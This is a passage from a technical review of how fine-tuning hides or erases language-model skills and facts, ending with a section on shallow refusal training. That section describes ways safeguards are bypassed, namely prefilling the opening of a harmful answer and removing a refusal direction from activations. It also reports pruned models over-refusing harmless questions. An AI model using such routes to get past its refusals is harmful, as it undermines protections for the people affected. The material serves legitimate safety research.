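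Together, the tests are strong evidence that the Qwen students' mathematics was hidden rather than erased. Part of Llama-70B's skill was also hidden after full fine-tuning, but the tests don't show what happened to the rest. They also don't show whether training suppressed the old style or left it unboosted. Suppression is likely, as it was for the base model's own answers in Ren and Sutherland's runs. Scoring the student's old solutions before and after training, and scoring the start of each separately, would show whether the student had mainly stopped beginning in its old style.

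### The wrapper hypothesis

The idea that fine-tuning leaves old skills intact predates these experiments. *How does fine-tuning affect your model?*, a 2023 workshop paper, proposed that fine-tuning usually adds a small transformation, which it called a wrapper, on top of a skill the model already has. Jain, Kirk and colleagues (2024) give the full account in *Mechanistically Analyzing the Effects of Fine-Tuning on Procedurally Defined Tasks*.

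In the main experiment, Jain and colleagues trained a small transformer to count how often certain letters appear in a string, then fine-tuned it to count only the letter *b*. In some versions of the fine-tuning data, every string contained exactly one more *b* than *a*, so the model could get the right answer by counting *a* and adding one. A model that did this would still have its old skill, and the step of adding one would be the wrapper.

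To find the wrapper, Jain and colleagues searched for the neurons whose removal most improved counting of *a*. In models fine-tuned with a small learning rate, removing only 5 to 15 neurons largely restored the old skill and reduced accuracy on *b*. Removing so few neurons would probably not have restored the skill if fine-tuning had destroyed the counting procedure.

They also trained a linear probe on each layer's output to predict the number of *a*s. On strings without the artificial relation between the two letters, the probe usually worked about as well on the fine-tuned models as on the original. It did worse when the model had rarely practised counting *b* before fine-tuning and the learning rate was ten times larger. The probe shows only that the count was still available inside the model. The evidence that the model used it comes from the neuron removal.

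The wrapper was clearest when the model could use the old skill as a shortcut to the new task, because there was then little pressure during training to damage that skill. In a related test, Jain and colleagues built a transformer whose weights implemented a known program for counting *a*. After fine-tuning to count *b*, it still attended to *a*, except when the learning rate was larger and the shortcut was absent.

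They also trained models to write short stories, then fine-tuned them on stories without plot twists. Probes could still detect twists in the models' internal activations, and the models returned to writing twists with less training than a model that had never seen any. This task is closer to ordinary language modelling, but the simplest version of the fine-tuning did not remove the twists, which still appeared in 44% to 69% of stories.

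In larger models, fine-tuning can do more than add a thin wrapper over an intact skill. *Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting* (2026) compared SFT with reinforcement learning on science questions in Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct. The model learned the task faster with SFT, but SFT disrupted more of the circuits behind its earlier abilities. Those circuits may still be easy to repair, so the result doesn't prove that SFT erased the abilities.

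### Learning rate and general ability

The learning rate, which sets the size of each training step, can determine how much general ability a model loses. In *SFT Doesn't Always Hurt General Capabilities*, Lin, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained three models on medical calculations at two learning rates. They measured general ability as average accuracy on instruction following, school mathematics and short programming problems.

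| Model | Medical, rate 10⁻⁶ | Medical, rate 5×10⁻⁶ | General, rate 10⁻⁶ | General, rate 5×10⁻⁶ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 49.5 | 54.6 | 62.0 | 33.4 |
| Qwen3-4B | 54.8 | 57.8 | 78.4 | 54.3 |
| Gemma3-4B | 55.9 | 55.1 | 67.3 | 26.6 |

The larger learning rate raised scores on the medical task by an average of 2.4 points and lowered general ability by 31 points. Developers who choose settings only by performance on the new task would therefore pick the more damaging rate for two of the three models. In a separate product-classification task, the larger rate did about as well as the smaller one when the training answers contained only a label. Lin, Wang and colleagues attribute this to such answers having fewer improbable tokens. The result also fits the style explanation, since a bare label has no reasoning style to copy.

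Joshi and colleagues found a similar trade-off in a 7-billion-parameter model. On tool use, a lower learning rate and smaller batches reduced the score on the new task by 1.0 point but preserved 9.3 points more of the old abilities. This did not work for bar exam questions, where the settings with the best combined result gained 23.3 points on the exam but still lost 9.9 points elsewhere.

*Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-tuning of Language Models* suggests why a lower learning rate helps. In its experiments on artificial text, the number of steps needed to change a model's outputs grew in inverse proportion to the learning rate, while the number needed for accumulated noise to degrade its internal representations grew with the inverse square. At a tenth of the learning rate, the outputs take ten times as many steps to change and the representations take a hundred times as many to degrade,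 so when the model has learned the new behaviour, it has gone only a tenth as far toward losing the old representations. Noise may therefore matter in very long or aggressive training even if it doesn't explain the losses after brief chat training.

Small steps take more computation and can't create room for new knowledge. Marek and colleagues trained a model with only 6 million parameters on 100 billion tokens, enough to nearly fill its capacity, and then fine-tuned it on Spanish. It could not improve its Spanish without getting worse at English, even with a penalty for departing from its earlier predictions. A model of the same size trained on far less text could learn Spanish without that loss. Spanish probably overwrote some of the first model's English, which a change of prompt or style would not bring back.

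## Facts that seem forgotten

Hidden knowledge is easier to tell apart from erased knowledge for facts than for skills, because experimenters can invent the facts and control exactly what the model has seen. In *Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning of Language Models*, Zheng, Cai and colleagues (2025) trained a model on statements about 100,000 fictitious people, each with six attributes such as a birthday and an employer, and then taught it to answer questions about them. When they then trained it on 20,000 new people, its accuracy on the original questions fell from nearly 100% to about 10% within 150 steps.

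To find out whether the facts were still stored, Zheng and colleagues retrained the model on half of the original questions and tested it on the other half. The retraining data contained none of the tested facts, so the model could not relearn them from it. Accuracy returned to nearly 100% when they retrained the model from step 150, and to 96% when they retrained it from the end of the run. They call this kind of loss spurious forgetting. In their view, the model keeps its knowledge but loses "task alignment", the ability to apply that knowledge to the task.

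Changing the prompt can also restore capabilities that a model seemed to have lost, as in work by Kotha, Springer and Raghunathan (2024) that Palit and colleagues cite. *How do language models learn facts?* (2025), by contrast, described a similar collapse in the first few hundred steps of fine-tuning as erasure. It found that the model's attention patterns stayed stable, and concluded that the new facts had corrupted the old ones in the feed-forward layers, which are thought to store many of a model's facts. But stable attention doesn't show that the old facts are gone, because something else may be keeping the model from producing facts it still stores.

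### A collapse that reverses itself

Palit and colleagues found that old facts can come back without retraining on old data. They pretrained a small transformer on two sets of 2,000 fictitious people, A and B, until it recalled every fact. For each attribute, such as hometown, they had randomly split the possible answers into two halves, one used for people in A and the other for people in B.

They then fine-tuned the model on one of two versions of a dataset about 500 new people. In version C, the answers came from both halves, and in version B′, they came only from the half that B used. Because the people were new, the data overlapped with the old sets only through the answers.

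Fine-tuning on C slowly lowered recall of both old sets. Fine-tuning on B′ left recall of B mostly intact, but recall of A collapsed before the model had learned the new facts. It partly recovered as the model learned them, then slowly declined. In a transformer with the usual feed-forward layers, recall of A fell to 53% by step 30, returned to 93%, and later declined to 75%. In the main version, which had only attention layers, it fell as low as 12%. Nobody in A appeared in the fine-tuning data, so the model can't have relearned these facts, which must have survived the collapse.

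### A small model of the collapse

To explain this, Palit and colleagues used the small network described earlier, which associates keys with answers. A key stands for a question, and it has a part that all facts share and a part of its own:

kᵢ = √α μ + √(1 − α) eᵢ

Here μ is the shared direction, eᵢ is a random direction specific to fact i, and α sets how much the keys have in common. In the biographies, the shared part corresponds to the wording common to all hometown questions, and the specific part to the person's name. The network multiplies the key by a weight matrix W₁, rescales the resulting internal vector to a fixed length, and multiplies it by a second matrix W₂ to get the logits of the answers. The rescaling is a form of normalisation, which every transformer also uses.

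This network goes through the same collapse, recovery and erosion only when all three ingredients are present. If the keys share little, or if the new answers come from the whole vocabulary instead of one region, the network forgets gradually, with no collapse or recovery. Without normalisation, the old facts collapse and never return.

### How the common shift hides old facts

Training on a new fact moves the internal vector of every fact with a similar key. For small steps, an old fact a moves by an amount proportional to

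−(1/n) Σ_b (k_b · k_a) δ_b

where n is the number of new facts and δ_b is the gradient of the loss with respect to the internal vector of new fact b. The overlap k_b · k_a plays the same role as K in Ren and Sutherland's formula. The specific parts of different keys are nearly at right angles, so the overlap is close to α for every pair. Every old fact therefore moves by about −α times the average of the δ's, which is the same distance in the same direction.

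That average is large only if the errors on the new facts point in similar directions. When fine-tuning on B′ begins, the model spreads its guesses about new people over both halves of the answers, but the correct answers are all in B's half, so every error includes a push toward that half. With C, these pushes largely cancel.

The common shift is also fast. Each new fact's own error moves its internal vector with weight 1/n, while the average error moves every vector with weight α. In the small network, with 128 new facts and α at 0.5, the average error has 64 times the weight of a fact's own error. The model therefore learns which half the new answers are in long before it learns which answer belongs to whom.

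An invented example shows what this does to an old fact in A. The fact's internal vector has an individual part of length 1, which favours the correct answer, and a common shift of length s, which favours the new answers' half. Normalisation divides both parts by √(1 + s²) to keep the whole vector at length 1. Suppose the individual part then contributes up to 6 to the correct answer's logit and up to 2 to the logit of another answer in the same half, while the shift contributes up to 5 to the logit of an answer in the new half.

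| Stage | Shift s | Correct answer | Other answer in its half | Answer in the new half |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 0 | 6.0 | 2.0 | 0 |
| Shift growing | 1 | 4.2 | 1.4 | 3.5 |
| Bottom of the collapse | 2 | 2.7 | 0.9 | 4.5 |
| Recovery | 0.5 | 5.4 | 1.8 | 2.2 |

The individual part is the same in every row. At the lowest point of the collapse, the correct answer ranks below its competitor because the shift favours the competitor and takes up most of the vector's fixed length. The correct answer still ranks above the other answer in its own half, and it overtakes the competitor again when the shift shrinks.

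### Why the shift shrinks and erosion continues

The shift shrinks because it eventually worsens the model's predictions of the new facts. A new fact's internal vector also has an individual part, which at first points to a wrong answer. A larger shift makes that part smaller, which reduces the error. Once the model has learned the fact, the individual part points to the right answer, and making it smaller worsens the prediction. Training then reduces the shift for both old and new facts.

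Palit and colleagues derive an equation for the rate at which s changes:

ds/dt = α√d · σ(σγ_shared − sγ_individual) / (s² + σ²)^(3/2)

Here d is the number of coordinates in the internal vector and σ is the length of the individual parts. The two γ's measure how strongly the shared and individual directions favour the correct new answers over the model's current predictions, averaged over the new facts. At first, γ_shared is positive and γ_individual is negative, so s grows. Once the predictions have moved to the right half, γ_shared stays near zero. When γ_individual turns positive, the whole expression becomes negative and s falls. Without normalisation, the equation reduces to ds/dt = αγ_shared, which has no γ_individual term to reduce the shift.

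Recovery is incomplete, partly because the force that reverses the shift weakens as errors on the new facts disappear. W₂ also keeps some bias toward the new answers. When Palit and colleagues froze W₂ during fine-tuning, recovered accuracy rose from 56% to 61%.

Erosion comes from the small, random overlaps between the specific parts of the keys, which the common shift does not include. Each new fact pushes each old fact slightly in its own direction, and nothing in the training pulls the old fact back, so these changes accumulate as long as the new facts produce errors. They also move old facts toward particular wrong answers. When the small network got an A fact wrong, it gave the answer of the new fact with the most similar key twice as often as that of a random new fact.

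Preventing the collapse doesn't prevent the erosion. When Palit and colleagues removed the shared direction from every training update, the collapse disappeared, but recall of A after 5,000 steps was 45%, compared with 51% in ordinary training. Including 16 of the 128 A facts in every batch helped the other 112 mainly during the collapse. At its lowest point, their recall was 50% instead of 17%, but their final recall was only 62% instead of 54%. Repeating a fact seems to protect it. In *Latent Knowledge as a Predictor of Fact Acquisition* (2026), a model already knew 43 pairs of biological terms and identifiers, and the pairs included in fine-tuning were 90% less likely to degrade than those left out.

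### Tests in the transformers

The small network was designed to show the effect, so interventions in trained transformers are better evidence. Palit and colleagues averaged the change in logits over all A facts about the same attribute and subtracted that average from each fact's logits. At the lowest point of the collapse, this raised recall from 53% to 99% in the transformer with feed-forward layers and to nearly 100% in the one without. Only the slow erosion remained, so a common bias in the logits was necessary for the collapse.

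The common change alone was not always sufficient. When everything specific to each fact was removed, the collapse was shallower. The common change brings many old facts close to losing, and changes specific to each fact make them lose. These specific changes matter more with feed-forward layers.

In the attention-only transformer, as in the small network, most A facts kept their correct answer ranked first within its own half. The share was 86% when overall recall was 12%, and 83% after 500 steps, so this ranking eroded much more slowly than overall recall collapsed.

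The timing of the collapse depends on how much the model has learned. Changing the learning rate and batch size moved its lowest point between step 34 and step 100, but the model always recalled between 36% and 44% of the new facts at that point. Higher learning rates made the collapse deeper. Some of the damage researchers attribute to high learning rates may therefore be temporary, at least when they measure it early in training.

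### The test in a pretrained language model

Palit and colleagues then fine-tuned OLMo 2 1B, an open model pretrained on ordinary text, on new facts and tracked 422 facts it could already recall. In one run, the new facts paired invented people with random employers, cities, citizenships and languages. In another, the new facts paired real products with manufacturers the model couldn't name. None of the new answers began with the same token as the answer to a tracked fact.

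Recall of the old facts rose from 87% to about 93% before collapsing. The model initially gave a wrong first token for 54 of these facts. In 47 of those cases, the correct answer already ranked first among the possible answers, and only a word that was not a possible answer ranked above it. Fine-tuning made answers in general more likely, which corrected many of these errors.

To test the mechanism, they removed the strongest direction from each weight matrix's change since the start of fine-tuning, because the shared push should be concentrated there. As a control, they removed a random direction of the same size.

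| New facts | Step | Old facts, as trained | Strongest direction removed | Random direction removed | New facts, as trained | Strongest direction removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented people | 80 | 28% | 77% | 28% | 3% | 1% |
| Invented people | 400 | 38% | 70% | 38% | 90% | 40% |
| Real products | 80 | 73% | 88% | 73% | 46% | 25% |
| Real products | 400 | 55% | 79% | 55% | 100% | 66% |

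At step 80, the model trained on invented people had lost more than half of its recall while learning almost nothing. Removing one direction per matrix restored about 200 facts. The edit uses the original weights, so it isn't a pure test of what the fine-tuned model stores, but a single direction is unlikely to store so many separate facts.

The edit also lowered the model's accuracy on the new facts, so it might only have undone some of the training. To check, Palit and colleagues compared edited and ordinary models with the same accuracy on the new facts. With real products, when new-fact accuracy was 34%, the edited model recalled 88% of the old facts and the ordinary model recalled 73%. No point in the ordinary run matched the edited model on both measures.

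With real products, recall of the old facts never recovered in ordinary training. Palit and colleagues suggest that the kind of product is a clue to the kind of manufacturer, so the shared direction keeps helping the model choose between the new answers and training doesn't remove it. This explanation fits the small network, but the two sets of new facts also differ in other ways, and the study covers only one pretrained model. Whatever the cause, the edit reversed much of this seemingly permanent loss, so most of it was not erasure.

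### New facts that resemble old ones

The erosion account predicts more damage when new facts have keys similar to those of old ones. Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026) found this in Qwen2.5-1.5B, in *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*. In their main experiment, they trained the model on 8,000 facts it already knew and 8,000 it didn't. Accuracy on known facts left out of training peaked at 93%, then fell to 78% as the model learned the new facts. It stayed at 96% when the training data contained no new facts.

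Kaplan and colleagues then taught the model the countries of invented places. Some had names built from real ones, such as "Bergadena", from Bergamo and Pasadena, and others had random identifiers, such as "Loc_fcfb46ee". The model learned both kinds completely. With a million new facts, its score on facts it had known fell 39 points after training on the realistic names and at most 4 after training on the identifiers. With 10,000 facts, they also tested mixtures of the two. The drop grew from 2.1 points for pure identifiers to 3.8, 7.2 and 10.3 as the names became more realistic.

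This is strong evidence against a general shortage of space, because the identifiers should have caused one too. The small models in Marek and colleagues' experiments, by contrast, were trained until they were nearly full. This result also fits the distinction between a common shift and interference specific to each fact. The new answers were ordinary countries, which the old facts used too, so there was no separate region for a common shift to favour.

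Penalising changes to the model's predictions, measured by KL divergence from an early snapshot, reduced the loss in the main experiment from about 15 points to 2, and the model still learned almost as many new facts. Penalising changes to the weights didn't achieve this. Kaplan and colleagues acknowledge that some of the original loss may be impaired recall. They did not run a relearning test, so the results are better evidence of what causes the loss than of whether the facts are gone.

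### More training questions, worse answers

More fine-tuning data can also lower factual accuracy. In *Analyzing the Effects of Supervised Fine-Tuning on Model Knowledge*, Ye, Yang and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned five Llama models on questions about ten location-related topics. They sorted the training facts by how often the base model completed them correctly. The table gives results for Llama-3-8B, averaged over test questions on the same topics at five difficulty levels.

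| How often the base model got the training facts right | 240 examples | 1,920 examples | 1,920 examples, 20% of weights restored |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 55.3% | 45.0% | 54.8% |
| Up to a quarter of the time | 58.0% | 52.4% | 58.3% |
| A quarter to half | 59.3% | 58.8% | 62.2% |
| Half to three quarters | 59.1% | 57.7% | 58.9% |
| More than three quarters | 54.0% | 55.2% | 58.7% |

Ye and colleagues report that models trained on 1,920 examples did up to 14% worse than models trained on 240. That figure seems to compare 1,920 unknown facts with 240 partly known ones, so it mixes the effects of quantity and familiarity. With unknown facts alone, the drop was about 10 points. With the best-known facts, models trained on the larger set did slightly better, which contradicts the paper's claim that performance peaks at 240 examples regardless of the data.

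The drop for unknown facts was much smaller on fourteen other topics, from 52.4% to 49.4%. A common shift toward the new answers should mainly hurt facts with other kinds of answers. Those facts were hurt less, which looks more like interference between similar facts.

Ye and colleagues compared the fine-tuned and base models' predictions for the first token of the answer. They took the fine-tuned model's ten most likely tokens, rescaled both models' probabilities over those ten, and calculated the KL divergence. The divergence fell as the training set grew from 60 to 240 examples, then rose, most of all with poorly known facts. Larger divergence was associated with lower accuracy on well-known facts. This measure can miss a correct answer that has dropped out of the top ten. It also doesn't show whether the correct answer still outranks similar ones, which distinguished hiding from erosion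 in Palit and colleagues' experiments.

Ye and colleagues ranked the weights by relative change, meaning the size of the change divided by the original value, and reset the most changed ones to their original values. Resetting 20% of the weights reversed over 90% of the total relative change and raised accuracy in all five cases. They conclude that up to 90% of the updates did nothing to improve the model's knowledge. But a tiny update to a weight near zero can be a very large relative change, so 90% of the total relative change is not 90% of what training did. Resetting 60% of the weights reduced accuracy to below 2%. The restored values came from the base model, so this recovery needs the same caution as the edits to OLMo.

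### Outcompeted or erased

The clearest cases of outcompeted facts are the collapse of A and the loss that Zheng and colleagues reversed. In both, the facts returned without the model seeing them again. Most of OLMo's loss at step 80 was also of this kind. It is less certain that A's answers were merely unboosted. Their order relative to one another didn't change, but fine-tuning may have lowered them all, since the model initially gave those answers to questions about new people and SFT lowers such guesses. Comparing their logits with those of unrelated words would settle this.

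The slow erosion of A and B, and the damage from names like "Bergadena", look more like erasure, because they affect individual facts and removing a common shift does little to restore them. But these experiments did not measure how much training it would take to relearn the eroded facts. Testing recall in several ways would also help. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues, 2026) found that GPT-5 and Gemini 3 could reproduce 95–98% of a set of Wikipedia facts when given the preceding text, but could not reliably answer questions about 25–33% of them without reasoning first. Running both tests before and after fine-tuning would show whether it had damaged the stored fact or only the model's ability to retrieve it when asked.

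The best evidence on how much training relearning takes comes from grammatical rules, not facts. In *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-tuning of Language Models*, researchers stopped fine-tuning at different points and retrained the network on text that followed the deleted rules. Soon after the rules had vanished from its output, the network relearned most of them much faster than a randomly initialised network learned them. After much longer fine-tuning, it relearned only the rules at the highest level of the grammar faster than the randomly initialised network, and it relearned the others more slowly.

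## Harmful completions after refusal training

A base model will often answer a request for help with a crime, because its training text contains answers to all sorts of questions. To prevent this, developers train it on example refusals, usually followed by preference training or reinforcement learning that favours refusing. The aligned model rarely gives a harmful answer when asked directly. Most of the evidence suggests that refusal training makes the openings of harmful answers less likely but has much less effect on the text that would follow. If so, the model still has the ability to write the answer. But alignment also seems to reorganise the weights that harmful answers depend on, and some kinds of training do change the later text.

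### Comparing the two models token by token

The main measurements come from Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*. They took 330 harmful requests and had a version of GPT-3.5 that no longer refused write an answer to each. They then fed these answers into the base and aligned versions of Llama-2-7B and Gemma-7B and calculated the KL divergence between the two versions' predictions at each position:

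KL(k) = Σᵥ π_aligned(v) log [π_aligned(v) / π_base(v)]

The sum runs over every token v in the vocabulary, and each probability is conditional on the request and the first k − 1 tokens of the harmful answer. In both model families, the divergence was much higher at the first few positions than later. After a few harmful tokens, the aligned model's predictions were close to the base model's.

Sampling gave a similar result. The aligned model, Llama-2-7B-Chat, wrote almost no harmful answers to these requests on its own. When Qi and colleagues supplied the first five tokens of a harmful answer, 42.1% of its completions were harmful, and with forty tokens, 57.0% were. The base model's rate was 68.6% with no tokens supplied. That rate would probably have been higher with the same starts, so alignment may have affected the later text, but far less than it affected the opening.

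This pattern is called shallow safety alignment. It implies that a model can produce harmful text whenever something gets it past its usual opening words, which would explain several known weaknesses of aligned models.

This concentration at the start also appears outside refusals. Lin and colleagues found the largest shifts at the start of answers to ordinary questions. *Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data* (Wang, Dravid and colleagues, 2026) found an even sharper peak after reinforcement learning on mathematics. In Olmo-3-7B and Qwen3-14B, the divergence from the base model peaked within the first two tokens and stayed small after that. Training raised the probability of one useful two-token opening from 0.14 to 0.65 in Olmo, and of a different one from 0.04 to 0.58 in Qwen. These measurements used the trained model's own solutions, so they aren't exactly comparable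 to those on harmful answers. Still, they suggest that refusal training is shallow for reasons that apply to much of fine-tuning.

### How a harmful answer can become 900 times less likely

An invented example shows how such a change affects a whole answer. The first four rows give the probabilities of different openings, and the last two concern one harmful answer that begins with the compliant opening.

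| | Base model | Aligned model | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal opening | 0.05 | 0.96 | 19 times more likely |
| Compliant opening | 0.45 | 0.0005 | 900 times less likely |
| Unrelated opening | 0.001 | 0.0001 | 10 times less likely |
| All other openings | 0.499 | 0.0394 | 13 times less likely |
| Rest of the harmful answer, given the compliant opening | 10⁻³⁰ | 10⁻³⁰ | None |
| Whole harmful answer | 4.5 × 10⁻³¹ | 5 × 10⁻³⁴ | 900 times less likely |

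The whole answer's log-probability has fallen by 6.8, all of it in the opening. The compliant opening is suppressed, because its odds relative to the unrelated opening have fallen 90-fold, from 450:1 to 5:1. The refusal's gain accounts for the remaining factor of ten, which the unrelated opening has also lost. The rest of the answer is unboosted, because its probability after a compliant opening hasn't changed.

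The KL divergence can't capture this distinction. In this example, the divergence at the opening is 2.73. The refusal's rise contributes +2.84, while the compliant opening's 900-fold fall contributes −0.003, because the formula weights each token by its probability in the aligned model. A high divergence at the start of an answer is therefore good evidence that refusals gained probability, but almost no evidence about whether compliant openings lost more than other openings did.

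Refusal training probably lowered the probability of harmful completions more than that of unrelated ones, because SFT most strongly suppresses the likeliest alternatives to the training answer, and base Llama-2-7B complied with most of the harmful requests. A direct test would give the base and aligned models the same harmful request and compare the log-probabilities of a compliant opening and an unrelated one in each model.

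### Base models can already finish a refusal

Refusal training can work while changing so little because base models can already complete a refusal once given its opening. Qi and colleagues gave the two base models the opening of a refusal, let them write the rest, and used GPT-4 to judge whether each result was harmful.

| Opening supplied | Harmful answers, base Llama-2-7B | Harmful answers, base Gemma-7B |
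|---|---|---|
| None | 68.6% | 85.4% |
| "I apologize" | 14.4% | 14.1% |
| "I am unable" | 8.1% | 3.9% |
| "I apologize, but I cannot" | 2.1% | 1.0% |

With the longest opening, the base models gave harmful answers about as rarely as the aligned versions did with no opening (0% and 2.1%). The base models' weights are the same in every row, so nothing has suppressed the harmful text, and the opening alone has made other text more likely to follow.

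A base model could get a low score in this table without writing a good refusal, because the judge would also have counted an answer as harmless if the model apologised and then changed the subject. Aligned models' refusals are also quite formulaic. Llama-2-7B-Chat began 96.1% of its answers to these requests with "I cannot" or "I apologize", and an aligned Gemma began 96.7% with "I am unable". Training that only made those few words more likely would have achieved most of the safety improvement that this test measures.

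### Why training stops at the opening

Lyu, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment*, give a mathematical explanation. They assume autoregressive consistency, meaning that after the first few tokens of a refusal or a harmful answer, the base model predicts each further token with a probability above 1 − ε, where ε is small. SFT barely changes predictions that are already this confident. They show that the derivative of the model's predictions with respect to its weights is at most C√(2ε) at these later positions, where C limits how strongly the logits depend on the weights.

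Their theorem extends this from one update to many. A step that barely changes the later predictions leaves them confident, so the next step barely changes them either. By the end of training, the later predictions are still close to the base model's, while the opening predictions have changed. The result covers both SFT and DPO, but it requires a learning rate inversely proportional to the number of steps. This limits the total change in the weights, so the theorem describes light training better than a long run.

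The assumption of near-certainty is a bigger problem. Lyu and colleagues measured next-token probabilities in base Llama-2-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, using 256 harmful requests, each paired with a refusal and a harmful answer. For both kinds of answer, the average probability rose sharply after the first few positions and then levelled off at around 0.5. They consider this high for ordinary prose, where many words could come next, and say it supports a softer version of their assumption.

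The theorem doesn't restrict the derivative at a probability of 0.5, because the bound there, with ε at 0.5, is C, and the derivative can never exceed half of C whatever the model predicts. The bound only becomes restrictive above a probability of about 0.875. Under the single-step formula, the training token's logit still rises by half the step size at 0.5, compared with nearly the full step for an improbable opening. A refusal can run to hundreds of tokens, so these smaller increases could easily add up to more than the increases at the opening.

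The pushes on later tokens probably don't add up, because they point in different directions. Suppose a share q of the training refusals continue the same text with a certain word, and the model gives that word a probability of p. If the logits can move independently, the word's average push per example is η(q − p). At the opening, with the figures from the invented example, the refusal's average push is η(0.96 − 0.05), or 0.91η. Later on, half the refusals might continue with "that" and half with "this". If the model gives each word a probability of 0.5, every example still pushes, but the pushes average to zero. The average push is therefore small whenever the model's probabilities are close to the word frequencies in the refusals, even if the model is uncertain of the next token. A base model that has read many refusals should come fairly close to matching those frequencies.

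SFT on refusals trains the later tokens of refusals but never includes the later tokens of harmful answers, so it can change those only through the weights they share with other text. Qi and colleagues point out that people writing training examples have no reason to write a refusal that starts halfway through a harmful answer. Reinforcement learning doesn't solve this problem, because it scores answers that the model writes itself. Once the model nearly always opens with a refusal, it hardly ever produces a harmful beginning to penalise.

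### Signs of refusal before refusal training

If refusal training mostly raises the probability of something a base model can already do, base models should contain traces of refusal. In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) studied 13 open chat models with up to 72 billion parameters. In each model's activation space, they found one direction that controls refusal. Removing the activations' component along that direction stopped the model from refusing harmful requests, and adding the direction made it refuse harmless ones.

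They then checked four base models for the directions they had found in the chat versions. Activations along each direction were again high for harmful prompts and low for harmless ones, although these base models do not refuse by default. This could mean that base models have a refusal mechanism that training later strengthens. Or it could mean only that base models represent whether a request is harmful, and that training connects this representation to refusing.

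Intervening in a base model helps decide between these. *Base LLMs refuse too* reports that a direction taken from the chat model's activations can induce or bypass refusal in a base model, so the direction affects what the base model writes before any refusal training. Without intervention, the base models refused 48% of harmful requests and the chat models refused 90%, while both refused 3% of harmless requests. In Qwen 1.5 0.5B and Gemma 2 9B, chat training appeared to strengthen an existing mechanism.

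The results for LLaMA 1 7B did not fit that account. It is the only model in the study whose training data predates the release of ChatGPT in November 2022. More recent base models were probably trained on text containing many chatbot refusals, so some of their apparently natural tendency to refuse may have been learned from those examples.

*There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) identifies several distinct refusal directions, and steering a model along four of them produces refusals in four different styles. A base model might contain only some of these directions, so finding one doesn't show that the model has everything an aligned model uses to refuse.

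Supplying an opening provides another kind of evidence because it doesn't directly change the model's weights or activations. Wang and colleagues tested short openings on base Olmo-3-7B, using 200 unsafe prompts and 250 safe prompts with similar wording. With one opening, 0.2% of the answers to unsafe prompts were harmful, compared with 42.4% for another that differed only in punctuation and spacing. An apologetic opening made the model refuse safe and unsafe prompts alike, including a question about how to stop a Python program. The opening with the 0.2% rate made the model more selective in its refusals, much like the chat-trained versions of Olmo.

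A base model that has just apologised will tend to refuse any request, harmful or not, so the low rate of harmful answers after an apology in Qi and colleagues' table could occur without any judgement about harm. The selective opening is better evidence that a base model can tell which requests to refuse and act on it.

These effects seem to come from associations in the training data. Wang and colleagues compared the model's internal states with those it had on training documents. They found that the apology moved the states toward those for text containing refusals, while the selective opening moved them toward those for worked reasoning. They also showed that such associations can be causal, though for mathematics rather than refusals. They replaced a word that often begins worked reasoning with "chicken" throughout part of the training data and retrained the model on it. When given an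 opening with "chicken", the retrained model scored 37.2% on a mathematics benchmark, compared with 2.4% for the model trained on the unedited data. Olmo's data includes a lot of synthetic reasoning, so its base version is further from plain web text than Llama-2-7B is. Other base models may respond much less to a change of opening.

### The weights behind harmful answers

In *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism*, Orgad, Wei and colleagues (2026) looked for the individual weights that harmful answers depend on. They multiplied each weight in an aligned model by its gradient of the loss on harmful answers, which estimates how much less likely those answers would become if the weight were set to zero. They then set the highest-scoring weights to zero, except those that also mattered for ordinary tasks.

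Removing about 0.0005% to 0.001% of the weights, or roughly 40,000 to 80,000 in an 8-billion-parameter model, was enough to cut harmful answers sharply, even under conditions that normally defeat refusal. The model kept most of its other abilities, with the largest loss in following instructions. Removing the next-ranked weights or a random set of similar size did not have the same effect.

The weights that Orgad and colleagues identified from one kind of harm also mattered for others. Removing the weights behind malware, for example, reduced hate speech and instructions for physical harm. These weights barely overlapped with those that mattered for trivia questions. When they tried the method on factual knowledge, they could not separate it from other abilities, so the method does not isolate every target it is applied to.

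These results are strong evidence that aligned models keep machinery for writing harmful answers. Earlier work by Lee and colleagues similarly found that DPO bypasses the toxicity a model learned in pretraining without erasing it. The critical weights are only part of that machinery. A model with only those weights produces nothing useful, because harmful answers also require things such as grammar and general knowledge.

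Pruning reduced the models' production of harmful text more than their knowledge about harm. They could still recognise harmful requests and explain why those requests were dangerous. Further training on harmful answers largely restored the lost behaviour, though some of the retrained models copied the form of harmful content without its substance. This recovery suggests that most of the knowledge had survived, but measuring how much would take a relearning test with a control.

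Part of the fall in harmful answers came from extra refusals. The pruned models became more cautious in general and refused more harmless questions about money, which implies that some of the removed weights normally suppress refusal. To account for this, Orgad and colleagues also disabled refusal. The pruned models then often responded to harmful requests with incoherent text, so the pruning had damaged more than their willingness to answer.

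Evidence from pruning suggests that alignment changes more than the opening of a response. Removing harmful answers without also damaging useful abilities was much harder in base models than in aligned ones. In the OLMo-3-7B checkpoints taken after pretraining and after SFT, most of the apparent separation between harmful answers and useful abilities depended on refusal and disappeared when refusal was disabled. From the DPO stage on, pruning could impair harmful answers beyond its effect on refusal.

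DPO may matter here because, unlike SFT on refusals, it can include harmful answers as the rejected ones, which pushes down their later tokens as well as their openings. For a token with a probability of 0.5, that push is half its maximum, large enough to allow a change that the theorem would rule out for nearly certain tokens. This explanation is speculative because DPO also comes after more training of every kind. Orgad and colleagues acknowledge that they can't fully separate the effects of alignment from those of extra training. Instruction tuning alone doesn't seem to be enough, since Mistral-7B-Instruct, which had no explicit safety training, showed no separation once they had disabled refusal.

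The two sets of results are compatible because a model's predictions for harmful text can stay close to the base model's while the weights that produce them change. *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-tuning of Language Models* similarly found that outputs and internal representations changed at different speeds. "Unboosted" therefore describes only the probability of the continuation, and alignment may still have changed how the model produces it.

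### Training on recovery from a bad start

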